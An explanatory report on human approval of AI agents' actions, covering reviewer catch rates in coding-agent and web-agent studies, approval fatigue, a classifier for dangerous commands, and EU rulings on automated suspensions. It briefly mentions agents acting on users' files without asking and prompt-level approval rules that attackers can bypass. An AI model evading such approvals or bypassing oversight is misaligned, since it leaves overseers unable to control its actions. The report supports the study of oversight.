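Singapore's framework gives companies official guidance on where to require human approval when they use AI agents. The first version dates from January 2026 and the update from 20 May, according to a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The digital ministry's launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, already included checkpoints for human approval as part of making people accountable for agents.

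IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, and it recommends approval in four situations:

- The action has high stakes, such as a final decision in healthcare or a step that could create legal liability.
- Nobody can reverse it, as with a payment, a deleted record or a message already sent.
- It is unusual. One of IMDA's examples is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
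- The user has asked to approve it, for instance any purchase above a certain amount.

The check for unusual behaviour is a useful addition to confidence routing because it doesn't depend on the model reporting low confidence. The carrier could require approval whenever the system proposes to suspend a courier with years of problem-free deliveries, even if the model's confidence is high. Limits set by the user would suit the retailer, which could ask to approve any cancellation of heater orders in January.

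IMDA also recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without pages of raw logs. The reviewer can accept or reject a simple action, but it may be more productive to let them edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, which could expose dispatchers who confirm without opening the photograph.

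In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the agency prefers to have the surrounding system enforce approvals rather than rely on instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may forget or an attacker may bypass. If the courier system's vendor used an agent, the function that locks accounts should be unable to run without a dispatcher's confirmation, a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent to ask first.

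The framework's most complete example comes from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put every type into one of three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
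| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to accounts and data connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is close to the procedure for the carrier, but it includes the option of leaving the agent out, which companies may be reluctant to use. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such tiers but not that Dayos drew them in the right places. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful. If the agent gives the wrong person access to salary records, that person may already have read them by the time the company withdraws access two weeks later.

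## What reviewers catch and what their overrides do

The case for reviewing the carrier's suspensions rested on guesses that dispatchers catch 60% of the wrongful ones and overturn only 5% of the correct ones. In several recent experiments, reviewers caught less than 60% of errors. In other studies, reviewers changed correct decisions often enough to lose money.

### Earlier experiments

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. The workers who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They could have matched it by copying the score, so on average their changes made the predictions worse. They also couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm were.

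*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. Combinations were more likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI on their own, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. Because the model has read only the complaint, a dispatcher probably outperforms it if they can see the delivery photograph, but probably not otherwise.

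The comparison sets a high standard because a reviewer can improve on the software and still do worse than an expert working alone. The evidence is also getting old. According to the abstract, reproduced on the website The Living Library, the search covered January 2020 to June 2023, before companies widely used agents that carry out long tasks.

### Errors in work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

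Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. They were usually confident when they missed one, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 misses that had a rating. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any single task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people, respectively.

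Time was a better sign of a good review than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably time spent repairing the error, so doubling the time for every review wouldn't necessarily help reviewers catch more errors. In the successful reviews, participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and a smartwatch gave no reliable sign of who would catch an error. A carrier that monitored its dispatchers' clicks or pulse would learn little about how well they review.

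Redesigning the reviewer's screen may not help much either. In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had correctly answered questions by browsing the web. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and 77% with a redesigned screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each screen, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. But the new screen raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

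In the first study, an agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts it estimated the child's price because it hadn't found one. Three participants noticed, but none of them then arrived at the right total. In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A dispatcher could make the same mistake with a screen that ticks off "complaint received", "record checked" and "threshold reached", since every step would be in order even though the photograph was missing.

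### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

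Anthropic also ran a test in which testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A program that classifies commands stopped 937, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as the session went on.

Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default on several of its plans. A classifier can also reach a high catch rate by blocking many harmless commands, although Anthropic says the classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because it compares people only with other people.

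Users of the same product reject 39% of the agent's plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through single commands. That may overstate how carefully they read plans, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. The finding still supports asking a person to approve a plan before asking them to approve forty separate steps.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described growing less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect a deadline rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid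 hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Such reports mostly record failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A carrier therefore encourages automation bias if its dispatchers can confirm a suspension with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

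| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | Hidden errors in code | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | Wrong answers from a web agent | 54% on either screen |
| Anthropic | Testers of a coding agent | Dangerous commands | 14% |

The participants in these experiments weren't checking couriers, and how many errors they caught depended on how hard the errors were to see. But the carrier's review pays for itself only if dispatchers catch at least about 27% of wrongful suspensions, and working through a long queue of similar cases is more like the last experiment than the other two.

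### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to do it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents does more lasting damage than fatigue, which may pass after a night's sleep. Reliable oversight takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task. People who hand the task to an agent use all three less, so they become worse overseers as the agent becomes more capable. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, they may reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

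This is a position paper with no measurements of its own, and the feedback loop through training is a prediction. Its evidence for the loss of skill comes from other people's studies and from developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. One cited study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That may show they made less effort while writing, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at spotting errors.

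Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors did the task themselves, which is related to reviewing but not the same.

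Some recent evidence points against a loss of skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing hidden errors than people with less. This is weak evidence because the experiment tested only 36 participants, once each, but a large loss of skill might have shown up in the results. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, which is too fast for skills to fade.

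Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs the user to authorise each step in real time, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also reject better explanations as a solution, because explanations need attention too and can create unwarranted trust. The higher confidence on the redesigned screen supports their point about trust. Whether people will adapt is much less certain. A company could find out by testing the same reviewers without AI every few months for a year or more and comparing them with colleagues who had kept doing the work by hand.

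*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), the longest of the recent studies, followed eight university tutors for three months and examined how they experienced the work rather than what they caught. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work manageable but repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made it less dull. The researchers also used the comments once to revise the assistant's instructions, which made the purpose of commenting clearer, but the tutors still doubted its impact.

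The study didn't count the errors the tutors caught, so it can't show whether the tutors got worse at catching them, but it suggests why a reviewer might stop trying. Dispatchers who never hear whether a suspension they rejected had been wrong will have the same doubts as the tutors. The carrier could reduce those doubts by reporting back to the dispatchers each week.

Workload can have a similar effect much sooner. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to read every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

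### Professionals who overrode the wrong recommendations

Gaube and colleagues use the term "synergy" for a reviewer intervening when the system is wrong and otherwise leaving it alone. This standard is more demanding than error detection alone, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

Experienced people can be far from that, as a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group received recommendations from a system that took gender and nationality into account, a second received them from a system that ignored both, and a third decided alone. The researchers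 told the first group that relying on its system could lead them to discriminate.

The two groups with AI followed the AI's recommendations equally often. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men, so the human check did not filter out the system's bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

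But even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Some of their overrides followed their own preferences for men or women, Germans or Italians. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had done in a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the system. Because of their overrides, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

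This probably exaggerates the cost of overriding, because the researchers had trained the systems on the same pool of applicants. The professionals also saw only the facts the systems used, so they had little basis for overriding them well. An override that loses money isn't always a mistake, either. The discriminatory systems predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones, so a banker who refused on principle to follow one might have earned less.

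### When overrides help in ordering, packing and forecasting

Supply chain staff often have facts that the software lacks. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four companies whose planners adjusted statistical forecasts by hand. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners were right less often when they raised a forecast than when they lowered one, which suggests that they were too optimistic.

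It makes sense that large overrides help more than small ones. A planner at the retailer who doubles the forecast for heaters usually has a reason, such as a promotion that nobody has entered into the system. A planner who changes 100 heaters to 103 is probably reacting to last week's sales, and can reduce the error by three heaters at most. Suppose the planners make 40 large changes a month that save an average of €50 each, and 160 small ones that lose an average of €15 each. Their overrides then lose €400 a month. If they stopped making the small changes, their overrides would save €2,000 a month, and they would have more time for the large ones.

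*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a car parts retailer. Overrides by the merchants who managed the products reduced profitability by almost 6%. They raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature ones. The software had less sales history to learn from for the growing products, so the merchants' knowledge was more useful there. For parts that had sold steadily for years, the software's data probably already covered what the merchants knew.

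In packing, a worker may override the software because its instructions are hard to carry out. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software tells workers which box to use. Workers deviated from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they knew a better solution. In other cases they used a larger box because they couldn't fit the items in as tightly as the software had calculated, or didn't want to spend the time.

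Rather than forbid this, the researchers trained a model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those orders in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share of these orders that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut the orders' average packing time by 4.5%. Frequent overrides of the same kind can therefore be a sign that the system needs to change. If the carrier's dispatchers keep rejecting suspensions of couriers who deliver to one block of flats, the problem is most likely the building's parcel room, and the vendor can add a rule for it.

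An override is most likely to help when the person can name a fact that the system didn't have and that would change the decision, for example that a photograph shows the parcel with the neighbour. A sense that the courier seems honest isn't enough. This rule is hard to follow because people overestimate what they know. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they could judge applicants case by case better than the AI.

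The company can check whether an override was right by storing the system's original decision next to it and comparing both with what happened. This is straightforward for forecasts, because the sales figures arrive whichever number the planner chose. Suspensions are harder to check. If a dispatcher reopens an account and no more parcels disappear, the override was probably right. If the dispatcher confirms the suspension, nobody finds out what the courier would have done, so the carrier has to investigate some confirmed cases separately.

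### Remedies with measured effects, and some without

**The reviewer can decide before seeing the system's answer.** *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion, in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most. With this approach, the carrier would show the dispatcher the complaint, the customer's instructions and the photograph first, and the theft label only after the dispatcher has decided. This would not help if the photograph never arrived.

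**Planted errors.** The carrier can measure its dispatchers by planting cases with known answers, which might also keep the dispatchers alert. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes such tests, blocking the false action before it can do harm. It also proposes tracking how long approvals take and how many requests reviewers reject. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss test errors. Neither paper measures whether this makes reviewers better.

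In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and on average participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, people are more careful for about one task after a failure, and the carrier would have to plant errors constantly to keep its dispatchers alert.

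The effect of feedback may last longer. In that experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If dispatchers catch 12 of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%, which is imprecise but safely above the break-even rate. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a carrier that plants only obvious mistakes will measure a high rate and learn nothing about the hard cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer can easily reuse the data to evaluate staff.

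Rotating reviewers and giving them breaks costs little, and the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that it should help, though there is no good measurement of how much. But if fresh reviewers stop only 17% of dangerous commands, as the same figures suggest, a company that replaces them every half hour can't expect to do much better than that.

A company can limit how much a person can change the system's answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test results with the help of an imperfect model. People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when they could change each forecast only slightly, so a little control may be enough to stop people from ignoring the system.

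In the forecasting study from the four companies, by contrast, large adjustments helped and small ones did harm. The likely reason is that the planners had information the model lacked, about promotions and lost customers, while the laboratory participants had nothing to add. A tight cap suits reviewers with no extra information, but where they have some, the retailer would do better to block changes below, say, 10% and ask for a written reason for anything larger.

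**Making errors visible.** Participants in the coding experiment readily dealt with errors that made the automatic checks fail. A company may therefore gain more by making hidden errors visible than by asking reviewers to concentrate harder. For example, the carrier's contract with the vendor could require that cases without a photograph be marked incomplete. A simple program could also compare the photo's location data with the parcel's address. Dispatchers would then spend their time on cases where something is known to be wrong or missing.

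### Whether a weak check is worse than none

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. In Green's view, better screens and breaks would not solve the main problem, and the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use faulty or controversial systems. An agency can justify adopting a system it could not otherwise defend by saying that an official has the last word. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

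The same could happen at the carrier. Its managers might not have dared to let software suspend anyone over two theft labels if no dispatcher were involved. Having a dispatcher click "confirm" 60 times a day lets them defend the practice to couriers and the retailer, although it may be hardly any safer.

One reply, made by Walter (2023) in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, is that companies should use human overseers only in cases where human oversight has been shown to prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine made a similar case for mandatory tests, noting that results differ by task: people have taken over from self-driving cars in time and corrected bad advice in child welfare cases, but have failed to prevent discriminatory decisions in policing and sentencing. In the experiment the article reports, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several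 rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

This reply accepts most of Green's argument and is close to Green's own proposal. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and to support any planned human oversight with evidence. The public would then have to approve both through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

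The two positions differ on what follows when reviewers fail the test. Under Green's proposal, if a system is acceptable only with human oversight, an agency that can't show the oversight works has no case for using the system. A rule that covers only when to use human overseers lets a company remove the reviewer and keep the system. Anthropic responded to its test by replacing the reviewer with software that performed better, which is reasonable if the software does catch more. The carrier has no such replacement, so if its dispatchers reject only two of 20 planted suspensions, dismissing the dispatchers would save wages but leave the couriers no safer. Until the carrier finds a check that works, it should leave accounts open unless someone has time to investigate properly.

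## When courts and regulators accept human review as real

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software takes alone. A carrier may hope to avoid this restriction by having a dispatcher click to approve each suspension, even if the dispatcher almost never rejects one. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much the human reviewer must actually do.

### Decisions that software takes alone

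Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

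The article has applied since 2018, whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. It almost certainly covers the courier's suspension, because no person took part and the courier lost a day's income. The carrier could argue that its contract with the couriers makes automatic suspension necessary, but the vendor's product has a setting for human confirmation, which was off, and that option suggests otherwise.

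A recent fine makes it risky for the carrier to also argue that one lost day is too little to count. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities. Software blocked accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, attributes the finding against Uber to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

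Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. If the courts believe Uber, they could overturn the finding on permanent deactivations. The finding on temporary suspensions seems more likely to stand, because Uber's main defence there is that they were short.

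Firms add a person to the decision because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a dispatcher makes the decision with the software's help, the article doesn't apply, and the carrier doesn't need to obtain consent or argue that automating the decision is necessary.

### A reform that has not yet changed the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package whose AI half has already amended the AI Act. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a trade press article, reports that the new text would list the conditions under which firms may automate decisions and state that they may do so even where a person could have decided instead. If the proposal is adopted, the carrier could rely on its contract with the courier,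 and the unused confirmation setting would no longer count against the carrier.

Member states seem to have little interest in this change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed it, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that the change was missing from a draft of the Council's first compromise text. The GDPR half of the package was still before the Council and Parliament in mid-July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). No amendment to Article 22 appears to have passed by early December, so the existing text applies.

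### What Uber said its reviewers did

In an older case, four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software flagged possible fraud and members of a risk team then investigated under internal protocols, according to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati. *March 2021*, a case summary by WageIndicator, reports that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam court that first heard the case accepted that people had made these decisions.

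The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. The risk team worked in Kraków, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the appeal notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and offered too little proof that they had really weighed these drivers' cases. The court concluded that their review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, and therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

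Uber lost because it could not prove that its employees had made a real decision. The court did not hold that a remote employee who starts from a software alert can never make one, and a firm with better records might have won with the same procedure. Sign-off by two employees was not enough, so the carrier would gain little by having two dispatchers confirm each suspension if it couldn't later show what they had looked at.

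Because the drivers won, Uber also had to tell them which factors were behind the decisions and how much weight each carried, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the drivers' union. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In October 2023, another court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

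Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, won a linked appeal on the same day, mainly about access to information. According to WageIndicator, they asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, among other things. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used the score and the profile. Scores like these can affect a driver's income long before anyone closes an account. If the carrier's reliability score also determines who gets the well-paid routes, a dispatcher who checks only suspensions leaves the allocation of those routes without human review.

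### When the score is already the decision

A firm can supply only a score and leave the decision to its customer, rather than employ reviewers itself. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the results to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the bank made the decision.

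In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the customer "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank took a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have owed none under Article 22.

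The ruling moves part of the accountability up the chain to the firm with the knowledge. Whether it reaches the courier system's vendor depends largely on whose score the reliability score is. The duties in Article 22 fall on a controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A supplier that only handles data on a customer's instructions is a processor. SCHUFA was a controller, with its own database and many customers. The vendor could be in either position:

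- If it calculates scores separately for each carrier, from that carrier's records and by rules the carrier has chosen, it is probably a processor, and the carrier remains answerable under Article 22.
- If it pools records from all its customers, so that a bad score follows a courier from one carrier to the next, it looks much more like SCHUFA.

The vendor in the example is somewhere in between, because it handles the carrier's data but sets the threshold for suspension itself. A court might well see setting the threshold as deciding how to use the data.

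If the vendor is a controller, review by the carrier's dispatcher might not protect it under SCHUFA. A dispatcher who sees only a theft label and a low score, and confirms 59 of 60 suspensions, is drawing strongly on the score. The vendor would then need its own legal ground for the decision and would have to explain the score to couriers. If it relied on a contract or consent, it would also have to offer them human intervention, although nobody on its staff has ever dealt with a courier. The vendor could reduce that risk by showing the dispatcher the delivery photograph, since a reviewer with independent evidence depends less on the score. SCHUFA therefore gives the vendor its own reason to make an improvement that the carrier would otherwise have to negotiate for.

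The same logic seems unlikely to extend to the model supplier, which sorts text for the vendor and has no say in what the labels are for. It could in theory extend that far, because two of the supplier's labels are enough to suspend someone.

Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other kinds of scoring. PPC Land mentions an Austrian decision in September 2025 against automated credit indicators. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. These cases concern credit, and applying Article 22 to couriers' scores is an inference that no court seems to have tested.

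### Who may suspend an account under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 largely removes the consent and contract exceptions in Article 22 for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. This rule covers self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive applies to platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, so it probably covers the carrier.

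The directive's other rules deal with what happens around that decision:

- **Oversight.** The platform needs enough staff to oversee its automated systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years it must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.
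- **Explanation.** A worker can ask a named contact person to explain a decision that software took or supported. For a suspension, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
- **Review.** The worker can ask the platform to reconsider, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. If it has infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

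The protection from dismissal is the most unusual of these rules, and Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent. A dispatcher who reopens 15 accounts in a bad week worsens the carrier's figures, and may hesitate if the next contract depends on them. The two-week limit for review may be reasonable for a disputed rating, but it is too slow for the suspended courier, whose parcels were gone within minutes.

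The directive also does not define how much thought a human decision requires. A platform could have an employee press "suspend" 60 times a morning and claim that a person made every decision. Courts will probably treat such a practice much as the Amsterdam judges treated Uber's risk team, but none has yet done so under the new rules.

Most couriers can't rely on these rules yet, because a directive generally binds private firms only once a member state has put it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian news report based on EUobserver's count. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three states,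 without Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. A carrier with couriers in Milan and Berlin must therefore have a person decide suspensions in Milan under the new rules, but whether it must do so in Berlin still depends mainly on Article 22.

### Enforcement against delivery platforms in Italy

In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian company of the food-delivery group Glovo, €5 million under the GDPR for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the company sent an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The authority found that Foodinho used automated systems to score riders, assign orders and exclude people from the platform without properly securing their right to human intervention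 and to contest the result. It ordered the company to provide these safeguards and rewrite its deactivation messages.

A €2.6 million fine in 2021, partly over Foodinho's scoring of riders, had evidently not solved the problem. The message to the dead rider also shows that a reviewer may need to know very little to catch a mistake. Anyone who had tried to contact him before the company sent it would probably have discovered the error.

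However, reviewing individual cases can't fix a bad rule. Simet and Bacciarelli describe how a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo in 2020 because its system cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A reviewer who checked whether a rider had missed the shift would have confirmed the penalty every time, so someone with authority over the rule had to change it.

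### What makes a review count

No court or regulator has published a complete test, but their requirements overlap. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) notes in a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Under the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the software and, according to PPC Land, are expected to use it when a case warrants it.

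| Mark of a real review | Where the support comes from | What the carrier could show |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | EU guidelines, Dutch draft guidance, Platform Work Directive | Dispatchers have reopened accounts without asking a manager |
| Competence | EU guidelines, Uber appeal, directive | Who reviewed the case and what training they had |
| Access to the facts | EU guidelines; indirectly the Uber appeal, where nobody had spoken to the drivers | The photograph, the customer's instructions and the courier's reply were on the screen |
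| Time | Indirectly the directive, which requires enough staff | Cases per shift and minutes spent on each |
| A record of changed outcomes | None requires it outright; the Uber appeal shows the cost of missing proof, and SCHUFA makes reliance on the score decisive | Each override, with the reason for it |

Of the five factors, authority has the firmest support in these texts and time the weakest, since none of them sets a minimum review time. A record of changed outcomes may still be the most persuasive evidence in court, because it shows that the other four were present. For example, a dispatcher who rejected a suspension after opening the photograph evidently had the authority, information and time to do so.

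By itself, the share of decisions that reviewers override is weaker evidence of real review than the reasons they give for individual decisions. If the software is nearly always right, an honest reviewer will seldom change anything. A carrier that told its dispatchers to reject one case in twenty would have a good-looking override rate, but the decisions would be arbitrary. Reasons are harder to fake, particularly if they mention facts the software didn't have.

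The carrier also can't shift the blame to a dispatcher who confirms everything. Reed and colleagues point out that the regulated firm remains responsible for preventing people from rubber-stamping an AI system's suggestions, through training and the way it organises the work. Even a review that meets all five conditions may miss many errors, as the experiments with reviewers suggest, but it gives the courier a decision that somebody can explain.

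### The objection about cost and speed

Companies automate suspensions because human review is slow and expensive. Reviewing the carrier's suspensions at €6 each costs about €131,000 a year. Waiting for a dispatcher also gives a dishonest courier time to steal more parcels, which is presumably what the carrier bought the system to prevent.

McClune (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that oversight should cost a little up front and save a great deal afterwards. That sounds plausible but needs figures. PPC Land puts Uber's fine at about 1.85% of its annual turnover. For a carrier with sales of €20 million, the same percentage would be €370,000, the cost of nearly three years of review. But a firm has to multiply the fine by the chance of getting one, and the same PPC Land article cites European statistics in which the Dutch authority imposed fines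 in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. A carrier that thinks only about fines might reasonably decide to take the risk.

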